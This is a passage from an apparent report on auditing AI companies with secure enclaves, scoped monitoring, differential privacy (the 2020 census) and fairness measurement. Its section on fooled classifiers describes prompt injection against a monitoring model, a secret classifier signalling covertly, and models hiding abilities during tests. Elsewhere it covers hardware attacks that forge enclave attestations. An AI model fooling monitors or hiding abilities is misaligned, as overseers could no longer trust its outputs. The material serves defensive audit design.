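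At the prices Schnabl and colleagues paid, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to come from comparing the GPU with ordinary processors outside an enclave. Generating the answers in the imaginary company's 10 million conversations, at 500 tokens per conversation, would cost about $290,000 a month in these enclaves and $6,000 on a GPU. Both are far below the $6.4 million estimated earlier for proving the answers.

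The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. On a test with 500 prompts, the two models gave toxic answers in 2.4% and 2.6% of cases, a difference of about one answer. An enclave can do the compression itself and attest that the small model came from the large one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike.

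Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of these problems. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using an Nvidia H100 GPU. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of both, the two organisations reviewed and approved it, and the enclave ran it on GPT-2 and the five rows.

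The audit took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the rest reading and approving code, and would probably need much longer for a test with real secrets at stake. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

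Two outside organisations ran the first of these audits with real secrets in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, in an H100 enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the tests. Its report, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or answers.

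Google also wanted to hide some of the code that runs the model, and hidden code might copy the prompts out of the enclave. The designers' solution lets each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting Gemini's code to fit this rule would have taken too much engineering. AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

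Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. The pilot therefore gave AVERI much better protection against an accidental leak than against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts. The technical report cites Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the enclave's computing overhead, but gives no running times or scores from the tests.

### Showing a model's internal signals

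Some evaluators want to examine a model's internals as well as its answers, for example because the model might have learned to hide a dangerous ability during tests. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to do this without giving evaluators the weights. The model would run in an enclave with a standard interface for requesting internal signals, and a controlled exit would limit how much information left the enclave.

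What leaves the secure hardware matters because internal signals can reveal the weights. The artificial neuron in the earlier example multiplies two inputs by secret weights and adds the results. If an evaluator sees that inputs of 1 and 0 give 2, the first weight must be 2. If inputs of 4 and 1 then give 5, the second must be −3. A frontier model has far more weights, but an evaluator who could take out unlimited signals might recover some of them in a similar way.

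The proposal describes the enclave technology as ready for production, and the interface as a design that still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried parts of a similar design. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. An existing open-source tool copied the model's activations, the values it computes while producing an answer. Pour Demain also demonstrated the controls on access and output. McCann-Sayles and Verma both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave.

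With the tool attached, GLM-5.1 took 33% longer inside the enclave than outside it, compared with only 7% longer without the tool. The GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, but with the tool, the CPU has to send each operation separately, and the enclave has to encrypt the extra traffic. The tool is also slow outside an enclave. In another set of timings, apparently from a different model, a task took 0.45 seconds normally, 1.57 seconds with the tool, and 2.17 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The 33% figure leaves out the tool's own slowdown, so an evaluator should plan for nearly five times the normal running time. That would be acceptable for a few thousand test prompts, but would take a lot of computation for a month of users' conversations.

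### Monitoring within a scope that both sides sign

*Verifiably-scoped monitoring* uses enclaves to monitor real conversations. A company that promises zero data retention can check each request as it arrives, but it can't detect an attack spread over many conversations. If it keeps the conversations, its customers can't tell what it searches them for. The same classifier can look for cyberattacks or political opinions, depending on its instructions. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes that the company and the customer agree on those instructions and let an enclave enforce them.

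Suppose the imaginary company wants to check a hospital's conversations for cyberattacks:

1. The company drafts a plan that specifies the data to use, the code to run, the wording of each instruction to the classifier, and what may come out. The hospital reviews it, and both sign. Any later change needs two new signatures.

2. The company stores the hospital's conversations in encrypted form. Only the enclave has the key.

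3. The company submits a question, such as whether several conversations together show an attempt to break into a computer system. The enclave first checks the question against the agreed monitoring policy. If the company asks about patients' diagnoses instead, the enclave rejects the question without applying it to any conversation.

4. An open-weight model inside the enclave reads the conversations and answers the question. Because its weights are public, both sides can try it on their own examples before they sign.

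5. A fixed program filters the result. It can remove text that looks like personal details, withhold results about very small groups, or reduce the whole result to a single yes or no.

The last step limits the damage if the model misbehaves. Even if somebody tricks it into outputting a patient's entire record, a filter that releases only one bit (a yes or a no) can't let the record through.

The limit applies to each run, however, so the company can learn more by combining answers from several runs. If it can choose which conversations go into each run, it can ask the same approved question about half the log, then about half of the half that contained a match, and so on. Among 10 million conversations, 24 answers are enough to find a matching one. The plan therefore also has to specify which conversations go into each run and how many runs the company gets.

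The designers have released a prototype that runs example plans on real enclave hardware, with a 31-billion-parameter model as the classifier, but it isn't yet ready for regular use. It also requires customers to accept a weaker promise, because the system stores their conversations, although in encrypted form. A thief could copy them and wait for a way to break the encryption. A court might order the company to preserve them, as happened with ChatGPT's logs, though the court would still need a way to get them decrypted.

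So far, the protocol gives the hospital assurance about the company, but it gives an outsider no assurance about either of them. For a third-party audit, the auditor could replace the hospital as the second signatory. For instance, the auditor might have the enclave check every week whether the company has trained a model on a particular set of personal data, and receive a one-bit answer each time.

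### Appeals and the public ledger

Because the classifier will sometimes flag innocent conversations, the protocol gives the flagged party a set period to appeal. That party can submit more context, such as a contract showing that a supposed attack was an authorised security test. It can also propose a follow-up question whose answer would clear it. The enclave evaluates the appeal under instructions that both sides have signed, so the flagged party doesn't have to show its evidence to the other side.

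The designers argue that a wrongly flagged party has the evidence to clear itself and a reason to produce it. If so, the two sides can accept a sensitive classifier that raises many false alarms but misses few real cases. But an innocent party may have no such evidence. For example, a student who asked how a famous computer virus worked might have nothing to submit except the flagged conversation.

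Appeals also take time. If the classifier flags 1 in 1,000 innocent conversations, the company's 3 million conversations under zero data retention produce about 3,000 false alarms a month. At ten minutes per appeal, customers would spend 500 hours a month appealing. Until those appeals were finished, a one-bit answer to "did the model ever give serious help with an attack?" would be "yes" every month, whatever the company did.

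A guilty party could also use appeals to get past the classifier, by submitting slightly different explanations until one worked. To discourage this, the enclave would keep a public, uneditable ledger for each plan, recording every rejected question and every appeal, successful or not. For a successful appeal, the model would briefly note what changed, such as the spelling of a name. A long series of failures would point to cheating, since an honest customer would need only an occasional correction.

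However, the ledger weakens the limit on output. The model writes its five words after reading private conversations, and five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits. Choosing from a fixed list of 16 reasons would reduce this to 4 bits. Even then, the public could see that a particular hospital was flagged repeatedly, unless the ledger hid the hospital's name.

### Classifiers that miss things or get fooled

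Appeals correct only false alarms, because nobody appeals when the classifier misses a harmful conversation. If the model gave serious help in 130 conversations and the classifier recognised 70% of them, the enclave would report 91. The company would appear to meet its limit of 100, and the attestation would still be valid. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) stresses the same gap between a valid attestation and a correct result in a design for judging research proposals.

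Some conversations may also contain text written to mislead the classifier, a technique called prompt injection. An attacker could end a request for attack code by claiming that the conversation is an approved exercise and telling any reviewer to mark it harmless. Finding wording that works usually takes several attempts, but because the classifier's weights are public, the attacker can practise on a private copy, where no ledger records the failures.

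Bicakci's design strips out hidden text, flags phrases that look like instructions, and records what it finds for an auditor to review. This would catch crude attacks but could miss a well-written one that looks like ordinary conversation.

A secret classifier would be harder to practise on, but its maker could train it to send signals through its answers. For example, it might report a violation whenever it detected that a rival AI company was using a certain training technique. The rival would win its appeal, but the report would already have revealed that it used the technique. One suggested remedy is to use five models from five organisations in different countries and release only the majority's answer, so that at least three of the five would have to collude to send a signal. This seems a sound defence against planted signals but a weaker one against prompt injection, since wording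 that works on one model often works on others.

### Letting the enclave fetch its own data

Like the other methods, the protocol can't detect conversations that the company removed beforehand. One objection is therefore that the enclave should connect to the company's data centre and make its own queries, instead of letting the parties choose what they submit.

Having the enclave query the company's systems would make cheating harder, because the company couldn't prepare one clean file in advance and would have to give consistent answers to many questions about its storage, traffic and computing use. But the queries would still go through the company's network and software, which could be programmed to hide a server or a database. To rule this out, the company would have to route all traffic through enclaves, and the auditor would have to confirm that no other route existed.

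The designers propose combining the enclave with a human evaluator. An evaluator with inside access, like the METR team at Anthropic, would first study the company's systems and decide which questions to ask. The enclave would then run those questions regularly, and the evaluator would return from time to time to check that it was still connected to the systems the company actually used. The company could start an unmonitored service between visits, so unannounced visits would be more useful than scheduled ones. The evaluator could also supply background that the model lacks, such as how the company assigns work to its computers.

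### Attacks on the hardware

All of these designs fail if somebody can look inside the enclave or forge its attestation. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that both are possible on widely used server hardware.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a physical attack disclosed in October 2025, placed a small circuit board between a server's memory and its motherboard to observe encrypted data passing between the memory and the processor. Less than a year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used a similar board to stop the memory from storing new data, so the processor kept using old data without detecting the problem.

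Other attacks need no physical access. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (*TDXRay*, 2026) attacked Intel enclaves using only software on the host machine, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD enclaves.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Secret keys, including those that sign Intel attestations |
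| DDRop | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the server's software | On Intel, protected memory and the means to forge an attestation |
| TDXRay | None | Control of the host's software | Users' prompts to language models |
| Mior | None | Control of the host's software | On AMD, protected memory and the means to forge an attestation |

Earlier work had put the cost of equipment like TEE.fail's at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes. With a stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign an attestation for a program running without protection. They could also pass off an attestation from somebody else's Nvidia GPU as their own, so adding a protected GPU doesn't solve the problem.

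TDXRay shows that the host can work out the words of a prompt without decrypting anything. Before a language model processes a prompt, software looks up each word fragment in a table. The host can't read the table's entries, but it can tell which parts of memory the software uses and infer the words from that. Protecting the GPU doesn't help, because the lookup happens on the main processor. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified several companies that rely on enclaves for private AI services, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also built a replacement for the lookup whose memory use doesn't reveal the words, and found the slowdown acceptable. An auditor who approves a program for an enclave should check that it includes a defence of this kind.

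Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail with security advisories. Both said that their products aren't designed to resist attacks requiring physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update couldn't repair the memory encryption in current chips.

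The weakness came from a deliberate trade-off between the strength of the protection and the amount of memory protected. Earlier Intel chips for personal computers had stronger protection, but only for about 512 megabytes of memory, while the server chips protect up to a terabyte. A large AI model needs the larger memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

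### Who holds the machine

The chip makers' position makes sense for a bank that rents a server from a cloud provider, because the provider guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its own customers. In an audit, however, the company under examination may own the building, employ the guards and control the server's software.

Suppose the imaginary company hosts the enclave that counts its harmful conversations. Its engineers could extract the attestation key from one server, run a lax classifier on that server without protection, and use the key to sign a statement that the approved classifier had found 50 harmful conversations. All the auditor's checks would succeed. Breaking the enclave would also let the company read the hospital's encrypted conversations, which it had promised not to do.

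Trask and colleagues say in the report on the Gemini pilot that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to defeat an enclave's guarantees. The physical attacks undermine this assumption, since neither needed the chip maker's help. AVERI was therefore relying on Google's good conduct as well as on the hardware, though nobody has suggested that Google attacked its own enclave.

Sakurai proposes that organisations issue certificates for the chips in their data centres, so that outsiders can check who controls a machine. The check adds only about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for machine owners, and AMD has one for cloud providers. These certificates help expose a stranger who pretends that a machine at home is in a guarded data centre. Sakurai's design explicitly does not cover attacks by owners on their own machines, so a certificate from an audited company would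 confirm only that the company has the machine.

A certificate would be more useful if an independent data centre ran the enclave and let both the auditor and the company inspect the server. The company might refuse to send its weights there, even encrypted, because the data centre's staff could attack the enclave too. But counting harmful conversations requires only the log and the classifier, so the company would not have to send the weights. Sending the log would expose users' conversations to a small additional risk, which some customers' contracts would forbid.

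Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. If different organisations held the machines and the auditor accepted only matching results, an attacker would have to break every enclave to forge a result. However, every machine would hold the confidential data, so an attacker could steal it by breaking just one.

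## The United States census as a test of differential privacy

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to publish the results of its 2020 census, and many outsiders have since studied how well it worked. In June 2026 the government banned the Bureau from using the method in new statistics.

### What the 2010 tables gave away

The census records each resident's age, sex, race and ethnicity. States use the results to redraw voting districts, and the results affect how the federal government distributes at least $675 billion a year. As Dwork explains in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), US law makes it a crime to publish census data in a form that identifies a particular person's answers.

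From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, exchanging some households' records with those of households elsewhere before making the tables, and it kept the details of the swapping secret. For 2010, it published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, almost 500 per person. That might be enough for Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack, so the Bureau tried a version of the attack on its own tables.

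*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, by Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), reports the results. Its simplest example is a block (the smallest census area) in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gives the resident's race, another their age and sex, and a third their ethnicity. Together, the tables describe a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29.

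For larger blocks, software searches for a list of people that fits every table. The tables for a block of 16 residents in Jefferson County, Alabama, show one man aged 67 to 69 and one white man aged 67 to 69, so these must be the same man. Similar deductions leave only one possible list of all 16 residents. Anyone who knows the man's name, address and age can then learn the race listed in his census record.

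Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, only one list of residents fitted those tables. These blocks average about 22 people, so they contain only 97 million people, or almost a third of the population. An attacker can confirm from the public tables alone that no other list fits. When the researchers left out two tables about race, the number of people in blocks with only one possible list fell to 83 million.

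A reconstructed list has no names, so to re-identify people, an attacker has to match it with another file that gives names, addresses, ages and sexes. *Census TopDown* (2022) says that the Bureau's staff correctly re-identified tens of millions of people. Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) gives the Bureau's figure with a highly accurate outside file as 179 million, or about 58% of the population.

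### Whether the matches were luck

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau hadn't compared its results with guessing, which they likened to running a clinical trial without a control group. There are around 160 common combinations of age and sex, so a random guess, such as a 43-year-old woman, has almost an even chance of matching someone on a block with 100 residents. If nearly everyone on the block is white, her race is easy to guess too. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated such guesses and concluded that chance would produce most of the matches.

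Muralidhar objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. If so, a match based on one reconstruction would prove very little.

Abowd and colleagues reply that only one list fits in the blocks where a third of the population lives, so Muralidhar's objection can't apply there. The objection still has some force in the larger blocks, where everyone else lives, but at most 20.1% of all the reconstructed records could differ from the Bureau's swapped file if ages are grouped as they are in the block tables.

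To test whether the attack did better than guessing, Abowd and colleagues looked at people in the solved blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. Guessing the most common combination would be wrong for all of them. The attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

This is convincing evidence that the tables revealed more than guesswork could. But 3.4 million people are only about 1% of the population, and the 58% figure includes many people whose race a stranger could have guessed from the neighbourhood. The old protections failed mainly for people who stood out from their neighbours. The experiment exposed only race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues suggest that people would care more about other census answers, such as whether they were in a same-sex marriage or had adopted a child, but they didn't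 try to reconstruct households.

### How the TopDown algorithm works

The Bureau had decided in 2017 that its older protections would not be enough for 2020, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). It developed a replacement called TopDown, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. For the data that states use in redistricting, it works roughly as follows:

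1. Officials choose which figures to leave exact. In 2020 these were each state's total population, the number of homes in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student dormitories, in each block. The number of people living in each block was not exact.

2. The program counts people at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. It sorts them by race, ethnicity, type of housing and whether they are old enough to vote, which gives 2,016 combinations. With 5.9 million blocks, there are nearly 12 billion cells for 331 million people, so almost all the cells contain zero.

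3. The program adds random noise to key tables at every level. Some of the noisy counts are negative.

4. Starting with the nation, the program looks for whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts, never negative, and consistent with the exact figures. It then does the same for the states, which have to add up to the national table, and continues down to the blocks.

5. The program turns the block counts into a list of artificial records, one per person. The Bureau makes all its redistricting tables from this list, so they agree with one another.

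The noise in the third step is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but the fourth step introduces a bias. Suppose a block group has five blocks, and all 40 of its Asian residents live in the last one. For simplicity, suppose the program has already set the block group's count of Asian residents at 40.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
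| True count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Noise | +5 | −2 | +1 | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| Noisy count | 5 | −2 | 1 | −4 | 41 | 41 |
| Published count | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 40 |

The published counts are the non-negative whole numbers adding up to 40 that are closest to the noisy counts. Different noise would have given different numbers, but it could never have pushed the four empty blocks below zero or the fifth above 40. The program therefore tends to move people from places where their group is concentrated to places where it is rare or absent. Abowd and colleagues call controlling such errors the hardest part of building TopDown. They also point out that every method that can change zeros but never publishes negative counts has this bias, including swapping.

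### The budget and the errors

The Bureau measured its privacy budget in rho (ρ), a unit from a variant of differential privacy that tracks combined losses more tightly. The final budget for the redistricting data was a rho of 2.63. In June 2021 the Bureau also expressed this budget as an epsilon of 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing, with a delta of one in ten billion.

An epsilon of 17.14 is far above the limit of 1 that Near and Darais associate with strong protection. It allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 28 million, but a change that large would require extremely unlikely noise. Because TopDown's noise follows a bell curve, one can also calculate what an attacker typically learns. Suppose an attacker knows everybody else's answers and thinks one person is equally likely to have given either of two sets of answers. Using all the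 noisy counts, the attacker would guess correctly at most about 87% of the time, compared with at most 73% for an epsilon of 1. This calculation excludes the figures that the Bureau published exactly, for which there is no such limit.

The table shows how the Bureau divided the budget for data about people. The last column gives the standard deviation that the noise in each cell would have had if the Bureau had spent a level's whole share on one table. The Bureau divided each share among several tables, so the actual noise was larger before the fourth step combined the counts.

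| Level | Average population | Share of the budget | Minimum noise per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 331 million | 2.5% | 3.9 |
| State | 6.5 million | 35% | 1.1 |
| County | 105,000 | 11% | 1.9 |
| Tract | 4,000 | 17% | 1.5 |
| Block group | 1,400 | 31% | 1.1 |
| Block | 56 | 4% | 3.1 |

This division favours some users of the data over others. Abowd and colleagues explain that redistricting benefits when more of the privacy-loss budget goes to small areas and detailed racial categories, while annual population estimates benefit when more goes to counties, tracts and detail about age.

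The Bureau added no noise to state totals. In its final tests on 2010 data, county totals were off by about two people on average. Block counts were much less reliable, since an error of even 3 people is about 5% of an average block's population. In 2021 the Bureau's acting director warned users that some blocks would appear to contain only children, and advised them to combine blocks into larger areas.

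The Bureau set an accuracy target for the share of an area's population that belonged to its largest racial or ethnic group. In its tests, this share was within 5 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time in block groups with as few as 450 to 499 people. This result is little evidence of how accurate the figures were for smaller groups in the same places. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, a 2024 study by Kenny and colleagues, found that TopDown was about as accurate overall as swapping. The errors were generally no greater than those from other sources, but they could be relatively large in places with few people.

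Those other sources of error can be large. Florida's total contained no noise, yet a follow-up survey suggested that the census had undercounted the state's population by about 3.48% (roughly 750,000 people), according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026).

### Redistricting and the courts

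Kenny and several of the same colleagues had been more critical in 2021. In *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting*, they tested a trial version of TopDown that the Bureau had released that April. They found that it systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed areas. They also argued that the errors would probably cause voting districts to break the rule that they must have equal populations, and that one could still predict people's race accurately from the noisy data.

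The Bureau raised the total privacy budget (epsilon) from 12.2 to 19.61 before releasing the real data, so the errors measured in the trial version don't carry over directly. *Census TopDown* was more reassuring. Using reconstructed data from Texas, it found that mapmakers could still draw districts with acceptably equal populations and detect racially polarised voting. The complaint about equal populations also assumes that the original census count was exact, which is hard to believe given Florida's undercount.

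Defenders of differential privacy answer the point about race by saying that the method was never meant to prevent predictions based on general facts, such as the earlier prediction about a smoker's health. Abowd and colleagues draw the same distinction. This reply is correct about what the method guarantees, but it won't reassure someone who expected the census to keep their race secret.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, and 16 other states supported the suit, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). A court declined to block the method that June. Alabama eventually dropped the case, and states drew their districts from the noisy data, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR story carried by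 Michigan Public.

America First Legal, a group co-founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, brought another case in Florida in September 2025 to force the release of new 2020 results. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed it in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. Their revised complaint focused on imputation, the Bureau's practice of filling in missing people statistically. The court dismissed that complaint in July, finding that the plaintiffs had no standing and were still too late. They have appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. Neither case has produced a ruling on whether differential privacy is lawful.

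### The ban and the 2030 census

Until 2026 the Bureau planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, prohibited "noise infusion" in all the Bureau's statistical products. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), directs the Bureau to prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort.

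The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't return to the method it used in 2010. It plans to release trial data for public feedback in mid-2027 before choosing a method for 2030.

The department's spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks listed differential privacy among the problems with a census that he said might have improperly given Democrats seats in Congress (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity*, 2025). Differential privacy can't have moved seats between states, because the government allocates them using state totals, which contained no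 noise.

Dwork, who helped to invent differential privacy, considers the ban political and argues that coarsening can fail to protect anyone. The following example is adapted from hers. Each of two towns in a county has one brewery and one bottling company. To hide how many people each business employs, the Bureau publishes only totals for pairs of businesses:

- Both businesses in South Bend: 28 employees
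- Both breweries: 32 employees
- The two publicly owned businesses, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company: 20 employees

The second and third totals add up to 52, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and each of South Bend's businesses once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 employees leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery employs 12 people. The Bureau could prevent this by publishing fewer totals, but it would have to check every combination of totals, including combinations with figures that somebody else might publish later.

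The rule's practical effects are still uncertain. Bureau leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*), but officials also conceded that the rule would make some data impossible to publish (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*). Both statements can be true if the Bureau keeps the products but publishes less data in them. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that the Bureau would have to redesign its 2030 redistricting data completely, and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable.

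The order has also delayed the annual American Community Survey, which businesses and local governments use for planning. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) said in August that it had not yet set a release date for the latest one-year results. More than 100 organisations asked the Commerce Secretary to postpone the rule, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick* (2026).

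A new president could revoke the order before the 2030 census. Congress could make the ban harder to reverse by passing the COUNT Act, which would specifically prohibit differential privacy. According to The Census Project's *Citizen Only Updated National Tally Act* (2026), the bill had eight cosponsors and was with several House committees in May 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

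### What an auditor can learn from the census

The Bureau published TopDown's code and the results of running it on the 2010 census, so Kenny and colleagues could find problems while the Bureau still had time to change the settings. Nobody outside the Bureau could have tested swapping this way, because the settings for swapping were secret. The imaginary AI company could likewise publish the program that adds noise to its count of harmful conversations and let the auditor try it on made-up logs. The auditor would still need other evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof, that the company had run the same program on the real log.

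Publishing the code doesn't settle how large the budget should be. A committee of Bureau officials chose the census budget, which *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes as "set as policy, not hard-wired". According to Abowd and colleagues, the committee generally decided how accurate the data had to be, then tried to minimize the privacy loss at that level of accuracy.

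An auditor should likewise insist that the two sides agree on the accuracy they need before anyone sees the count, because an AI company could use privacy as an excuse for a vague answer. If the imaginary company chose an epsilon of 0.01 for its monthly total, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141, and the auditor could hardly tell 50 harmful conversations from 200. The auditor should also ask for the noisy counts with any negative numbers left in.

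The census differs from AI verification in how far the party holding the data can be trusted. The Census Bureau lawfully holds everyone's answers, and TopDown relies on it to count them honestly and add the noise. The Bureau gains little from reporting 38 people on a block instead of 40, but an AI company may gain a great deal from reporting 95 harmful conversations instead of 105. The company's customers may also not want it to hold their conversations at all.

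The Bureau also takes its full count only once a decade, while an auditor might want figures every month. If the company used a privacy budget as large as the Bureau's whole redistricting budget on the same users each month, its total rho would reach about 32 after a year. An attacker who could guess a user's secret correctly 87% of the time after one month could guess it correctly more than 99.99% of the time after a year, if the secret stayed the same.

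Finally, the Bureau can check its count by sending interviewers back to a sample of homes, which is how it found the undercount in Florida. An auditor can't interview a model's users in the same way, particularly those who got its help with a cyberattack and have reason to deny it.

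## Fairness measurement at working companies

Employers and technology companies have used several of these methods to measure unequal treatment among real people, using messier data than the laboratory fairness proofs. In one case, an outside reviewer checked a deployed algorithm under a court-approved settlement.

### Boston's wage gap

The Boston Women's Workforce Council measures how much less women earn than men in Greater Boston. This requires payroll data, which most employers are reluctant to release, so researchers at Boston University built a system that uses secure multi-party computation to give the Council only combined figures. The Council explains this in *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*.

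The Council gives the size of three rounds in *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*:

| Report | Employers | Employees | Annual pay covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 | $11 billion |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 | $15 billion |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 | $17.4 billion |

In the first round, women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports that the Council found in 2023 that the gap had shrunk by 30%. Some of that change may reflect who took part, because employers volunteer and the group has grown. Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science* reports that even in 2021 the participating employers covered only 14% of the area's workforce.

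Employers could submit false payroll files, but they have little reason to, because nobody can trace the result back to them. For the same reason, the study can't be used to identify an employer that underpays women. Participating employers promise to check their own data for pay gaps, but they do so privately.

The organisers also have to decide in advance what to compute. Boston magazine's *City’s Gender Pay Gap Report a Good Start* criticised the first report for lacking information about race, although the Council describes the underlying data as broken down by race and gender. Nobody held the readable records, so the organisers could not look up the missing figure on request, as they could with an ordinary database. The employers would have had to take part in another computation.

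*PETs in Practice*, a case study by the Open Data Institute, notes that the technique still has few documented uses. Massachusetts has since adopted it for a statewide law on workforce data, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. At the release of the state's 2025 report, the Council's co-chair said the purpose was "economic progress not employer punishment", according to Boston University's *BU Hosts Secretary Jones to Mark Workforce Equity Milestone*.

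### Meta's settlement over housing ads

An AI auditor usually wants to judge one company, and the closest precedent is Meta's system for housing ads. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms chose which Facebook users saw these ads partly on the basis of characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and had to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

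"Variance" doesn't have its usual statistical meaning here. It compares an ad's eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's criteria, with the people who actually saw the ad. The comparison uses impressions, which are the times an ad appears on someone's screen, and it gives more weight to eligible people who had seen more ads in the previous 30 days. For each group, you take the difference between its eligible share and its delivered share, ignoring minus signs. The variance is half the sum of these differences:

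Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Black, 15% Hispanic and 5% other, but the ad's impressions are 70% white, 12% Black, 13% Hispanic and 5% other. The differences are 10, 8, 2 and 0 points. The variance is half their sum, or 10%, which is the share of impressions that would have to go to people in different groups to match the eligible audience.

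Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, but it doesn't record their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places. The probability that someone with surname *s* in ZIP code *g* belongs to race *r* is proportional to

Pr(*r* | *s*) × Pr(*g* | *r*)

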